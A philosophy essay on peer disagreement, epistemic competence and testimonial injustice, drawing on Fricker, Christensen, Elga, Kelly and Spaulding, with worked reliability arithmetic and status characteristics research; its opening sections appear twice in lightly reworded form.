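# Identity prejudice, epistemic competence and injustice in disagreement

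## Disagreement, competence and credibility

The epistemology of disagreement is the study of what people should believe when they learn that someone disagrees with them. You should revise your view a lot if the other person knows more about the matter than you do, but perhaps hardly at all if she knows much less. So both people have to judge how likely each of them is to be right. People often make these judgements quickly and on little evidence, and race, gender, age and accent are among the things that influence them.

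Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, takes an example from Anthony Minghella's screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*, set in the 1950s. Dickie Greenleaf has disappeared, and Marge Sherwood, who was soon to marry him, suspects that his supposed friend Tom Ripley has murdered him. Dickie's father, Herbert Greenleaf, has grown fond of Ripley and tells her, "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." Marge is right about Ripley. Greenleaf relies on a view of women as intuitive and men as rational, and gives no evidence against her suspicion and finds no gap in her reasoning. Fricker adds that he may not notice he is relying on this view and that he probably means to be kind.

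Greenleaf is wrong about the crime and also about Marge, whom he ranks below himself because she is a woman. How does prejudice distort such rankings, when does the distortion wrong the person ranked too low, and what should the two parties then believe? The vocabulary for answering these questions comes from two fields that developed largely separately, the study of disagreement and the study of epistemic injustice, the wrongs people suffer as knowers.

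### Peers, superiors and inferiors

In the broad sense common in this literature, two people disagree whenever their confidence in a claim differs noticeably. Philosophers call a degree of confidence a credence and place it on a scale from 0 (certainty that the claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Two forecasters with credences of 0.55 and 0.45 in rain tomorrow disagree, though neither is sure. The question they disagree about must also have a correct answer, or they must at least be reasonable in thinking it does, so a quarrel over whether olives taste nice doesn't count.

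A person's epistemic competence on a matter is how well she forms true and well-supported beliefs about it. Her competence, evidence and effort together determine how well placed she is to get a particular question right. An epistemic superior is better placed than you, an inferior is worse placed, and a peer is about as well placed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) gives an example of each. A baseball fan faces a superior when he argues about the greatest player ever with a sportswriter who has written several books on the game's history. An adult faces an inferior when she disagrees with a child who believes that Hell is at the centre of the earth. Siblings with equally good memories who disagree about the name of a town they visited on a childhood holiday are peers.

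Under the usual conditions, which Gerken sets out in *Disagreement and Epistemic Injustice from a Communal Perspective*, peers share the same evidence, are equally rational and competent, and have considered the question equally carefully. These conditions need only hold approximately. If two people matched in every respect, it would be hard to explain why they disagreed, so the conditions must allow for small differences in what they know and for one of them to make a mistake on a particular occasion.

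Peerhood is also relative to a claim or subject. A nurse and an accountant may be peers on local politics while each is the other's superior on questions in her own field. A ranking that places one person above another on every subject will therefore nearly always be wrong about at least one.

Some philosophers define peers as people who are equally likely to be right, whatever the reason. One person may have more background knowledge, the other more time and fewer distractions, and the differences may cancel out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two readings of "equally likely to be right": the judgment can be made before considering whether the two people disagree, or on the supposition that they do. Suppose you think Taylor is as likely as you are to judge correctly whether the planet is warming. You are very sure that it is, so you expect her to agree. You might also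 think that if she denied it, there would be a 95 per cent chance that you were right and she was wrong. Taylor would then be your peer on the first reading but not on the second.

Suppose Danny and Janice have kept track of the mathematics problems on which their answers differed. Danny was right on 40 per cent of them, Janice was right on 40 per cent, and both were wrong on the remaining 20 per cent. The next time their answers differ on such a problem, Danny should think Janice's answer as likely to be correct as his own, if neither has any special advantage. In the encyclopedia's terms, Janice is his conditional peer, and the hardest puzzles about disagreement concern such peers.

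Whether two people are peers does not depend on what they think of each other. For Gerken, someone is your apparent peer when the three conditions seem to you to hold and no obvious signs make it irrational to think so. Appearances can mislead in either direction. A stranger in an online forum may seem well informed but be "an overconfident ignoramus". Miragoli and Simion describe the reverse case in *Gender, Race, and Group Disagreement*, where a six-year-old disputes a principle in the theory of knowledge with his parent and, unknown to the parent, has read enough to be the parent's peer.

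That parent makes a reasonable mistake. Greenleaf also fails to see how well placed the other person is to judge, but he does so because of a stereotype. Such mistakes are easy to make because people in most real disagreements have little evidence about how they compare. Someone whose reasoning relies on an unconscious bias is especially unlikely to notice that he is the one less well placed to judge.

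### The restaurant bill

The standard test case comes from David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). Five people finish dinner, agree to tip 20 per cent, and decide to split the total evenly. Two of them, a man and a woman who are friends, each work out the shares mentally. He becomes highly confident that each share is $43, and she becomes highly confident that it is $45. They have divided many bills this way, and when their answers differed, she was right as often as he was. Neither is especially tired or has drunk much more wine than the other, and both feel as sure of their answers as usual.

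Christensen thinks he should clearly lose confidence in $43 and gain confidence in $45. He also thinks, though he grants that this is less obvious, that he should give the two answers roughly equal credence. This follows from the equal weight view, on which a peer's opinion counts for as much as your own. In the simplest version, the parties average their credences: if yours is 0.7 and your peer's is 0.3, both of you move to 0.5. They average only their confidence in each answer, so nobody should conclude that the share is $44, which neither calculation supports.

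Adam Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gave the view its name and argued that denying it leads to absurdity. Suppose that each time you and an equally reliable friend disagreed, you could favour yourself a little and be 70 per cent confident that you were right. After a hundred such disagreements, if they were independent of one another, you would have to be more than 99.9 per cent sure that you had been right more often than she had. You would have reached this conclusion just by disagreeing with her, without any outside check.

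The equal weight view is one form of conciliationism, the family of views on which disagreement with a peer should move your credence towards hers. Even giving equal weight to a peer's view need not mean averaging the two credences. Christensen's later paper *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* describes someone who has a credence of 0.92 in a claim, after lowering his confidence a little to allow for his own mistakes, and then learns that a peer's credence is 0.91. Her agreement is some evidence that he made no mistake this time, so he should raise his credence, even though averaging would lower it.

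Other conciliationists think that giving equal weight to both views requires too much revision from the person who got it right. Thomas Kelly imagines two acknowledged peers, Right and Wrong, whose shared evidence supports a credence of 0.2 in some claim. Right arrives at 0.2 and Wrong at 0.8. If they give each other equal weight and average, both finish at 0.5. Kelly finds it implausible that both are rationally required to move equally far when only one of them misread the evidence. On his "total evidence view", what each should believe depends on both the original evidence and their disagreement, so Right should stay closer to 0.2.

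Christensen accepts that Right and Wrong are not on a par but denies that this refutes the equal weight view. He takes the view to be a rule for responding to one piece of evidence, the disagreement itself, so Wrong can follow it and still be at fault for how he handled the rest of his evidence. I find nothing odd in this defence of the rule, but it leaves Right with a credence of 0.5 because he met someone who was mistaken, and Kelly's followers will find that unacceptable.

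## Disagreement, competence and credibility

The epistemology of disagreement is the philosophical study of what people should believe when they learn that someone else has answered the same question differently. Another person's dissent should move you a long way if she knows more about the matter than you do, but perhaps hardly at all if she knows much less. So each person has to judge how likely each of them is to be right. People often make these judgements quickly and on little evidence, and factors such as race, gender, age and accent sway them.

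In *Testimonial Injustice*, Miranda Fricker (2007) takes an example from Anthony Minghella's screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*, which is set in the 1950s. Dickie Greenleaf has disappeared, and Marge Sherwood, who was soon to marry him, suspects that his supposed friend Tom Ripley has murdered him. Dickie's father, Herbert Greenleaf, has grown fond of Ripley and answers her: "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." Marge is right. Greenleaf's reply relies on the idea that women are too intuitive to be properly rational, and it offers no evidence against her suspicion and no objection to her reasoning. Fricker adds that he may not notice he is relying on this idea, and that he perhaps means to be kind.

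Greenleaf is wrong about the crime and also about Marge, whose word he trusts less because she is a woman. Such cases raise the questions of how prejudice distorts judgments of this kind, when the distortion wrongs the person who is underrated, and what the two parties should then believe. The vocabulary for answering these questions comes from work on disagreement and work on epistemic injustice, the wrongs people suffer as knowers. The two fields developed largely separately.

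### Peers, superiors and inferiors

In the broad sense common in this literature, two people disagree whenever their confidence in a claim differs noticeably. Philosophers call a degree of confidence a credence and place it on a scale from 0 (certainty that the claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Two forecasters with credences of 0.55 and 0.45 in rain tomorrow disagree, though neither is sure. The claim must also be true or false, or the parties must at least be reasonable in thinking it is, so a quarrel over whether olives taste nice doesn't count.

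A person's epistemic competence on a subject is how well she forms true and well-supported beliefs about it. Competence, evidence and effort together determine how well placed she is to answer a particular question correctly. An epistemic superior is better placed than you, an inferior is worse placed, and a peer is about as well placed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) gives an example of each. A baseball fan faces a superior when he argues about the greatest player ever with a sportswriter who has written several books on the game's history. An adult faces an inferior when she disagrees with a child who believes that Hell is at the centre of the earth. Siblings with equally good memories are peers when they disagree about the name of a town they visited on a childhood holiday.

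Gerken, in *Disagreement and Epistemic Injustice from a Communal Perspective*, sets out the usual conditions for two people to be peers. They must share the same evidence, be equally rational and competent, and have considered the question equally carefully. These conditions need only hold approximately. If two people matched in every respect, it would be hard to explain why they disagreed, so the conditions must allow for small differences in what they know and for one of them to make a mistake on a particular occasion.

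Whether two people are peers also depends on the claim or subject. A nurse and an accountant may be peers on local politics while each is the other's superior in her own field. Ranking one person above another on every subject will therefore nearly always be wrong for at least one of them.

Some philosophers define peers as people who are equally likely to be right, whatever the source of those chances. One person may have more background knowledge, the other more time and fewer distractions, and the differences may cancel out. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses examples to distinguish two readings of "equally likely to be right". Suppose you think Taylor is as likely as you are to judge correctly whether the planet is warming. You are very sure that it is, so you expect her to agree. But you might also think that if she denied it, there would be a 95 per cent chance that you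 were right and she was wrong. You would then consider her as likely as you to be right overall, but less likely if the two of you disagree.

Danny and Janice have kept track of the mathematics problems on which their answers differed. Each was right in 40 per cent of them, and both were wrong in the remaining 20 per cent. The next time they disagree about a mathematics problem, if neither has a special advantage, Danny should think Janice's answer is as likely to be correct as his own. This makes Janice his "conditional peer", and the hardest puzzles about disagreement concern such peers.

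Whether two people are peers does not depend on what they think of each other, so they can be wrong about it in either direction. For Gerken, someone is your apparent peer when the three conditions seem to you to hold and no obvious signs make it irrational to think so. A stranger in an online forum may seem well informed but be "an overconfident ignoramus". In *Gender, Race, and Group Disagreement*, Miragoli and Simion imagine the reverse case, in which a six-year-old disputes a principle in the theory of knowledge with his parent and, unknown to the parent, has read enough to be the parent's peer.

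That parent makes a reasonable mistake. Greenleaf also fails to see how well placed the other person is, but his error comes from a stereotype. Such errors are easy to make because people in most real disagreements have little evidence about how they compare. Someone whose reasoning relies on an unconscious bias will find it especially hard to notice that he is the weaker party.

### The restaurant bill

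*Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen 2007) gives the standard test case. Five people finish dinner, agree to tip 20 per cent, and decide to split the total evenly. Two friends in the group, a man and a woman, work out the shares in their heads. He becomes highly confident that each share is $43, and she becomes highly confident that it is $45. They have divided many bills this way, and when their answers differed she was right as often as he was. Neither is especially tired tonight or has had much more wine than the other, and neither felt more or less sure than usual.

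Christensen thinks it is clear that he should become less confident in $43 and more confident in $45. He also thinks, though he grants this is less obvious, that he should give the two answers roughly equal credence. The equal weight view, on which a peer's opinion counts as much as your own, implies the same. In its simplest version, the parties average their credences, so if yours is 0.7 and your peer's is 0.3, you both move to 0.5. Because they average their confidence rather than their answers, nobody should conclude that the share is $44, which neither calculation supports.

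Adam Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argued that denying the equal weight view leads to absurdity. Suppose that each time you and an equally reliable friend disagreed, you could be 70 per cent confident that you were right. After a hundred independent disagreements, you would have to be more than 99.9 per cent sure that you had been right more often than she had. You would have reached this conclusion without any outside check, simply by disagreeing with her.

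The equal weight view is one form of conciliationism, the wider family of views on which disagreement with a peer should move your credence towards hers. Even giving a peer's opinion equal weight need not mean averaging the two credences. Christensen's later paper *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* describes someone who has a credence of 0.92 in a claim, after lowering his confidence a little to allow for his own mistakes, and who then learns that a peer's credence is 0.91. Her opinion is some evidence that he made no mistake this time, so he should raise his credence, although averaging would lower it.

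Thomas Kelly thinks the equal weight view demands too large a change from the person who judged the evidence correctly. He imagines two acknowledged peers, Right and Wrong, whose shared evidence supports a credence of 0.2 in some claim. Right arrives at 0.2 and Wrong at 0.8. If they average, both finish at 0.5. Kelly finds it implausible that both are rationally required to move equally far when only one of them misread the evidence. On his "total evidence view", what each should believe depends on the original evidence as well as on the fact that they disagree, so Right should stay closer to 0.2. Christensen accepts that the two are not on a par, but he takes the equal weight view to be a rule for responding to one piece of evidence, the disagreement itself. Wrong can follow that rule and still be at fault for misreading the rest of the evidence. This is a fair defence of the rule, but Right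 still has to move to 0.5 because he met someone who was mistaken.

On the steadfast view, you may sometimes keep your credence when a peer disagrees. One argument for it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Peter van Inwagen, appeals to evidence that can't be shared. You can tell a peer about an experience or an intuition, but you can't give it to her, so her dissent need not show that you misjudged your evidence. Richard Feldman answers with a case in which two people with equally good eyesight look out of the same window. One seems to see the dean standing in the middle of the quad, and the other sees nobody there. Both have private evidence, and Feldman thinks both should become a good deal less sure. A private insight helps only if you have some reason to think it is better than the other person's.

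### Evidence about one's own reasoning

Much of this dispute turns on higher-order evidence, which is evidence about whether you have judged your other evidence well. Chen and Worsnip, in *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, describe someone who is confident, on what looks like strong evidence, that a Democrat will win the 2024 US presidential election. A friend then shows her data on her past judgements, which reveal a strong tendency to wishful thinking about politics. The data suggest that her confidence is too high, and many philosophers think she should lower it for that reason, even though the data have no bearing on how the election will go. A peer's dissent can work the same way, as when a friend's answer of $45 is a sign that your $43 may come from a slip. Chen and Worsnip argue that dissent can also be ordinary evidence about the matter in dispute, just as a reliable person's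 word usually is.

Higher-order evidence can matter to one person and to nobody else. In an example of Christensen's, there is a 50 per cent chance that he has taken a drug that ruins his algebraic reasoning but leaves him feeling clear-headed. He should be far less confident than usual in his answer to an algebra problem, but a bystander working on the same problem can ignore the drug. Similarly, evidence that you have a prejudice gives you in particular a reason to distrust your own ranking of other people.

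According to Christensen's independence principle, you should not rely on the reasoning behind your own belief about a claim when judging how much weight to give the belief of someone who disagrees with you. At the restaurant, you may discount your friend's answer of $45 because she is exhausted, or because you checked your sum twice and she didn't, but not on the ground that the share is $43. Without some such rule, a non-expert could dismiss any number of experts on the ground that they disagree with him and he is right. As it stands, the rule does not exclude Greenleaf's reason, the belief that women are poor judges of evidence. That belief is a bad reason, but it involves no reasoning about Ripley and so is independent of the dispute.

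Philosophers still dispute both the independence principle and conciliationism itself. One critic has declared the view dead and another has found "no hope" for it; Justin (2025), in *More hope for conciliationism*, replies to both. Conciliationists face a hard case when a colleague, normally your peer on common historical knowledge, announces that the Black Death never happened. Meeting him halfway seems absurd, yet the independence principle appears to forbid dismissing him on the basis of the historical evidence. Justin narrows the principle so that it excludes only the reasoning that the disagreement puts in doubt. Someone who has also read a good article on the plague may then rely on the article. Justin admits that it is unclear where common historical knowledge stops. *Resolving Peer Disagreement about the Law* (Houghton, 2025) examines a practical case, the habit among lawyers, judges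 and legal academics of holding firm against colleagues who favour a different theory of interpretation.

### Credibility and identity prejudice

According to Fricker, anyone who listens to a speaker face to face must decide how much credibility to give her, and should match it to the evidence that she is offering the truth. That evidence concerns her competence and sincerity. A speaker who gets less credibility than the evidence warrants suffers a credibility deficit, and one who gets more has a credibility excess. An identity prejudice is a prejudice for or against people because of their social group. The central form of testimonial injustice occurs when a hearer's identity prejudice causes a credibility deficit. An innocent mistake about a speaker's expertise does not qualify, because on Fricker's account the prejudice makes the deficit wrong.

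Fricker thinks prejudice often slightly lowers a speaker's credibility without anyone noticing, and sometimes this is enough to stop the hearer from believing a claim they would otherwise have believed. Prejudice rarely makes a hearer reject something obviously true.

Her main example is far more extreme. In Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a court in Maycomb County, Alabama, tries a young Black man, Tom Robinson, in 1935 for the rape of a white girl, Mayella Ewell. His lawyer, Atticus Finch, proves that whoever beat her led with his left fist, and that Robinson's left arm has been useless since a machine injured it in his boyhood. In fact, Mayella tried to kiss Robinson and he ran. Under cross-examination, he explains that he used to do chores for her, unpaid, because he felt sorry for her. The all-white jury finds this presumptuous, since in their world a Black man may not pity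 a white woman. He loses whatever trust he had won, and they convict him.

Robinson is convicted and dies before he can appeal. Fricker insists that the jurors really believe he is guilty and do not privately accept his story. Prejudice has affected their judgement itself, which is why Finch ends his speech by begging under his breath that they believe Robinson.

The trial closely resembles a disagreement, because the jury must decide which of two people to believe. But the stereotype in the courtroom is mainly that Black men lie, whereas Greenleaf doesn't doubt that Marge is sincere and thinks only that she can't judge the facts. Theories of peer disagreement normally assume that both parties are honest, so Marge's kind of credibility deficit, in which competence is misjudged, bears on them most directly.

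### Why the two fields grew apart

Disagreement and epistemic injustice are naturally connected subjects. In *Old Bad Attitudes*, Pasnau (2022) traces the systematic study of misogyny to Christine de Pizan, writing at the start of the fifteenth century, and finds that her ideas illuminate both epistemic injustice and the epistemology of disagreement. Modern philosophers came to the two subjects with different purposes. Gerken points out that those who study disagreement inherited John Stuart Mill's interest in how dissent benefits knowledge. Work on epistemic injustice examines the links between moral value, knowledge and power in everyday life, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice*.

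Most writers on disagreement also chose to ask only what it is rational to believe when you disagree with someone you recognise as a peer. Miragoli and Simion call this narrow focus a "historical contingency". Christensen defended it in 2009 as a way of testing general principles on artificially simple cases before extending them to messier ones. This is a reasonable method, and the restaurant bill case would be useless as a test if one of the diners were prejudiced. But much of the work of extending the principles remained to be done. Betts (2023), in *Epistemic Peers, Disagreement, and Biased Judgment*, complains that philosophers present their answers to the idealised cases as though people ought to apply them to real disagreements, where people first have to judge who their peers are.

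Non-ideal epistemology studies what people should believe given real social conditions, including bias and injustice. It treats judging whether someone is a peer as part of the problem of disagreement. The name is recent. In *Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory in Epistemology*, McKenna and Dunne describe McKenna's 2023 book on the subject as an attempt to label a movement that had been under way for some time. Miragoli and Simion consider it a serious gap to leave this judgement out, because a theory about recognised peers does not cover a person whose prejudice keeps him from recognising one.

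## How prejudice changes who seems to know better

Elga separates two questions about using another person's opinion, namely how good a judge she is and how far her opinion should then move you. His equal weight view answers only the second. He leaves the first alone as "a huge, difficult, and domain-specific matter", and prejudice mainly affects how people answer that one. A mistake there carries over to the second question. As Betts notes, the usual advice to inferiors is to defer, so someone wrongly ranked as an inferior may give up a view she had good reason to hold.

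### From a face to a ranking

Drawing on social psychology, Shannon Spaulding reports in *Do You See What I See?* that people can classify a face by age, gender and race within 100 milliseconds of seeing it. They associate these categories with traits, such as old age with incompetence and women with warmth. People also infer traits like competence and trustworthiness from faces. Psychologists dispute how quickly people make these inferences, with estimates from 100 milliseconds to about a second and a half, but even the slower estimate leaves the other person no time to give a reason.

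These associations then affect how much a hearer thinks someone knows. Spaulding's *Mind Misreading* gives the example of an elderly woman, whom people habitually see as warm but not very competent. This impression isn't limited to a particular subject, so it can make her seem less knowledgeable even on questions where her age and gender are irrelevant. Finally, the hearer weighs her opinion according to how much he thinks she knows.

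On Fricker's account, as Boncompagni explains in *Prejudice in Testimonial Justification*, a hearer normally just perceives a speaker as trustworthy to some degree, without reasoning through steps like these. Greenleaf doesn't have to think "women are poor judges, and Marge is a woman" for her suspicion to strike him as intuition. People can override such impressions, but Spaulding thinks they need to be aware of them and have attention to spare, which tired or busy people often lack.

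### Reading people like and unlike oneself

Spaulding's larger subject is mindreading, the everyday task of working out what other people believe, want and intend. How people do this depends partly on whether they see the other person as similar to themselves, which changes with the setting. For example, Spaulding counts other runners as her in-group when the topic is hobbies, and other liberals when it is politics.

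When people want a quick answer, they tend to project their own beliefs onto members of their in-group and to rely on stereotypes about everyone else. Projection goes wrong when they overestimate the similarity, such as by assuming that the other person knows just what they know. This may be one reason why people mistake a better-informed friend for a peer. Stereotyping goes wrong when the stereotype is false or unrepresentative, or when the other person is more similar to them than she seemed. Spaulding argues that familiar situations are riskier than unusual ones. People think harder when something is unusual, whereas in a routine setting the habitual interpretation comes to mind first and is hard to dislodge.

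Careful thought doesn't always help. Eric Garner died in 2014 after a New York police officer put him in a chokehold, and the encounter was on video. Two friends, a Black radio producer and a white police officer, watched it together and talked for four hours, but found almost no common ground. The officer saw Garner as stalling and refusing arrest, while the producer saw him as trying to reason with the police. Spaulding suggests that each identified with different people in the video and so noticed different things. She offers this only as a sketch, and the two women probably also disagreed about how police and citizens ought to behave.

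Group membership also affects how people interpret a track record. They tend to credit their own group's successes to talent and its failures to circumstances, and to do the reverse for other groups. This matters for disagreement because the friends at the restaurant were peers on the basis of their past answers. If he had put her correct answers down to luck, he would have learned nothing about her from the same record.

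People also tend to think that they see things as they are while others are biased. In *Epistemic and Ethical Implications*, Spaulding cites evidence that people lower their opinion of someone's competence merely because that person disagrees with them. From these tendencies, she predicts that the person you take for a peer is most likely to be a superior from your own in-group, and that you will probably mistake both actual peers and moderately superior members of an out-group for inferiors. She allows that experts may do better within their own fields.

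Westra, in *When is mindreading accurate?*, thinks Spaulding is too pessimistic. Most of the beliefs people project onto others are mundane and widely shared, such as the belief that dark clouds mean rain. Some stereotypes are true, and someone who guesses that an American academic is politically liberal will usually be right. A long list of biases doesn't show how often people err, any more than a long list of optical illusions shows that eyesight is unreliable. I think this last point is correct, so Spaulding's prediction gives the direction of the errors but not their frequency. The defence of projection helps less in a disagreement, where you already know that the other person doesn't share your belief. Westra also concedes that the tendency to see bias mainly in other people is harder to defend as a useful shortcut.

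### Overestimation and underestimation

Gerken draws two theses from the same kind of research. Epistemic Overestimation is the thesis that social stereotypes, whether accurate or inaccurate, may lead people to think someone is better placed to know than she is. Epistemic Underestimation is the thesis that they may lead people to think she is worse placed than she is. Both theses are about what can happen, and Gerken warns against drawing stronger conclusions from a field with known methodological problems.

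Even an accurate stereotype can mislead. Suppose one person in four in a group answers a certain kind of yes/no question correctly 90 per cent of the time, while the rest do no better than chance. The group's average is 60 per cent. Someone who believes that its members are right 60 per cent of the time is correct about the group, but if he applies that figure to individuals he will be wrong about all of them, underestimating those who know the subject and overestimating those who are guessing.

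If he knows nothing else about the person, 60 per cent is still his best estimate. Westra likewise calls accurate stereotypes a fairly safe bet only when there is no information about the individual. But people who are arguing usually have some, since they can listen to each other's reasons. It is a mistake to keep relying on the group's figure after getting better evidence. Whether this also wrongs the person is a separate moral question.

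Overestimating one person can also weaken another's well-founded belief. In one of Gerken's examples, a meteorologist at a conference reasonably mistakes a layman for a colleague, so she should become less confident in her forecast when he disagrees with it. A stereotype, like the conference setting, can make someone look like an expert to people who have no other evidence that he is one.

### A worked example

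Some arithmetic shows how much a wrong rating can matter. Suppose two archivists, Alan and Beth, examine old letters, half of which are forgeries. They work independently. Let rA be Alan's reliability, the chance that he judges a letter correctly, and rB be Beth's. Alan says that a certain letter is genuine, and Beth says that it is forged. Either he is right and she is wrong, which has a probability of rA(1 − rB), or she is right and he is wrong, which has a probability of (1 − rA)rB. The odds that Alan is right are therefore

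rA(1 − rB) / [(1 − rA)rB].

If both have a reliability of 0.8, the odds are even and each answer should get a credence of 0.5, as the equal weight view requires. But if Alan rates himself at 0.8 and Beth at 0.6, the odds in his favour are 0.32 to 0.12, and he gives his own answer a credence of about 0.73. If Beth accepts the same ratings, she also gives his answer a credence of about 0.73.

Suppose that Alan is right about his own reliability but that Beth's is actually 0.9. The odds that she is right are then 0.18 to 0.08, so her answer warrants a credence of about 0.69, but Alan gives it 0.27.

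Alan and Beth have each updated correctly, but on a wrong figure for Beth. Elga's rule cannot reveal the error, because people who follow it use the ratings they already have. Elga accepts that relying on a mistaken rating can be reasonable when the evidence about someone is misleading. The two archivists also end up agreeing, so neither has any reason to look at the letter again. If Beth had kept the true figures, she would have assigned 0.69 to her own answer while Alan assigned 0.73 to his, and they would at least have discovered that they disagreed about each other.

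Out of a hundred letters, on average, Alan and Beth are both right about 72 and both wrong about 2. Beth alone is right about 18, and Alan alone about 8. If they could test the letters in a laboratory, they would soon see who was better. Even without a test, they have a clue in how often they disagree. People with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 should disagree about 44 letters in a hundred, but Alan and Beth disagree about only 26. To notice this, they would have to count their disagreements and think to calculate the expected number.

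The same formula shows how much each kind of ranking error reduces accuracy. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) shows that two judges who are both better than chance do best to follow the more competent one. In the table, the pair follow whichever judge they think is more competent and toss a coin if they think they are equally competent.

| Error | True reliability (Alan, Beth) | Assumed reliability (Alan, Beth) | Credence Beth's answer deserves | Credence it gets | Letters right per 100, at best | Letters right per 100, in fact |
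| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beth, a superior, taken for a peer | 0.8, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 90 | 85 |
| Beth, a peer, taken for an inferior | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 80 | 80 |
| Alan, an inferior, taken for a peer | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 80 | 70 |
| Beth, a superior, taken for an inferior | 0.8, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 90 | 80 |

When people mistake an epistemic superior for a peer, they suspend judgement on a question that should have been settled in the superior's favour. Onlookers can make the same mistake, and Gerken worries that they will then withhold judgement too readily. Mistaking an inferior for a peer has a similar effect, and it also harms the overrated person. Alan could learn from Beth by deferring to her, but he has less reason to defer if he thinks he is her equal.

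When Beth is a peer but is taken for an inferior, the pair get as many letters right as before, because following either of two equally good judges works equally well. Their results alone therefore don't reveal the problem. But Beth no longer influences the outcome, and both of them are 73 per cent confident where they should be undecided, so they may fail to check a letter that needs checking.

In larger groups it matters a lot whose competence people underestimate. The best way to combine independent yes/no opinions is a weighted vote, in which each person's weight is the logarithm of the odds that she is right. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits this result to Nitzan and Paroush, who proved it in 1982 for judges of known competence. In *Towards Group Learning*, Abramowitz and Mattei (2022) apply it to five experts with reliabilities of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The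 best weights let the last expert decide alone, and the group is right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent under equal weights. Abramowitz and Mattei then base the weights on poor estimates of competence, which are all pulled towards chance but still rank the experts correctly. The group is still right 89.8 per cent of the time.

Prejudice is more selective. If whoever sets the weights in the example knows four of the reliabilities exactly but rates the best expert at 0.6, the group is right only about 75 per cent of the time. It would have done better by giving every vote equal weight.

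### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formula assumes that the two archivists' errors are independent. If both trained under the same teacher and learned the same false rule about ink, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The formula also assumes that each archivist is as good at recognizing genuine letters as forged ones, and that nothing about the particular occasion matters. Elga's own rule does take the occasion into account, for example how sure each person was, or whether one of them thinks badly in hot weather.

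Nobody knows exactly how reliable they or anyone else is. Pasnau, in *Veiled Disagreement*, proposes using expected reliability, which is the average of the values you think possible, weighted by how likely you think each one is. For a single question, this average is enough for the formula, provided your uncertainty about one person is independent of your uncertainty about the other. Prejudice can still distort the average.

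The ratings must also satisfy Christensen's independence principle. If Alan first rates both of them at 0.8 but lowers Beth to 0.7 because she disagrees with him, he will assign his own answer a probability of about 0.63, even though his only reason for preferring it is that she rejected it.

A deeper doubt is whether people should be treated as instruments with known error rates at all. White, in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2012), asks whether a person should regard his own judgements in this way, as an outsider would. Unlike two thermometers, Alan and Beth can show each other the watermark and argue about it. A good argument may settle the matter whatever their ratings, if the listener is willing to consider it.

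In the formula, prejudice lowers the reliability a listener assigns to a speaker, and a good enough record would raise it again. Boncompagni doubts that this always happens. She compares prejudices to what Wittgenstein called hinges, background assumptions that determine what counts as evidence. A king raised to believe that the earth began when he was born would not accept carbon dating as evidence of its age, since he would suppose that the old-looking remains began with him too. If Alan's view of women works like this, Beth's word may carry no weight with him. The formula can represent that by setting her reliability at 0.5, which leaves his credence at 0.8 whatever she says, but it cannot represent his refusal to count her record of correct answers in her favour.

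## What experiments show about judging other people

The example of the two archivists assumed a rating that was too low and worked out what followed from it. Experiments are needed to find out whether race, gender or age lowers such ratings, and by how much. An ideal experiment would take two people who disagree, measure each person's competence, vary only the social group each appears to belong to, and ask each how likely the other is to be right. Hardly any study does all of this. Most measure something related, such as whether people change their answers, whom they would hire or whom they choose to speak for a group.

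### Influence between strangers

The closest research belongs to status characteristics theory. The sociologist Joseph Berger and his colleagues developed it from the 1960s, and Cecilia Ridgeway and others have extended it. A status characteristic is an attribute that a culture ranks, so that people expect more of those who have the higher-ranked form. Skill at arithmetic is a specific characteristic, because it concerns one kind of task. Gender, race, age and education are diffuse characteristics, which affect what people expect on almost any task. The theory applies when people work on a task together, want to succeed at it, and think it right to take one another's views into account.

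Under the theory's "burden of proof" assumption, a difference in gender or race affects what two people expect of each other on a new task unless something shows them that it is irrelevant. Nobody needs a positive reason to think it relevant. People then combine it with whatever else they know. If f₁, f₂ and so on are the strengths, from 0 to 1, of a person's links to success, and g₁, g₂ and so on are the strengths of her links to failure, the expectation for her is

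e = [1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…] − [1 − (1 − g₁)(1 − g₂)…].

Suppose a woman's good record at a similar task has a strength of 0.3 and her gender counts against her with a strength of 0.1. The expectation for her is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. For a man with the same record, whose gender counts equally in his favour, it is 1 − (0.7 × 0.9) = 0.37. Her record doesn't cancel the effect of her gender. If the theory is right, people keep using a group's reputation after they have better evidence about the individual.

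The standard experiment stages a long series of disagreements. Two participants sit apart and look at, say, pairs of black-and-white patterns, and each decides which pattern contains more white. Each then learns the other's choice and makes a final one. In fact the experimenter controls what they learn, and makes the partner seem to disagree on most rounds. The experimenter also gives them some information about each other, such as age or schooling. The task supposedly tests an ability with a name like "contrast sensitivity" or "meaning insight", so nobody arrives with a track record. Researchers count the share of disagreements in which a participant stays with her first answer. They call this share P(S), and the theory predicts that

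P(S) = m + q(e_self − e_other).

Here m is the share of answers participants keep when they expect as much of their partner as of themselves, and q is how strongly a difference in expectations affects them.

*Seeing the Forest Through the Trees* (Thye and Kalkhoff, 2009) compiles 28 of these experiments, published between 1968 and 2002, with about 3,200 participants in total. The table gives simple averages of their values for m and q, then applies the formula to an expectation gap of 0.4. The theory assigns roughly this gap to two people who differ in one diffuse characteristic and know nothing else about each other.

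| Setting | Experiments | m | q | Answers kept by the person ranked higher | Answers kept by the person ranked lower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original laboratory set-up | 18 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 70% | 62% |
| Video introductions and instructions | 6 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 67% | 55% |
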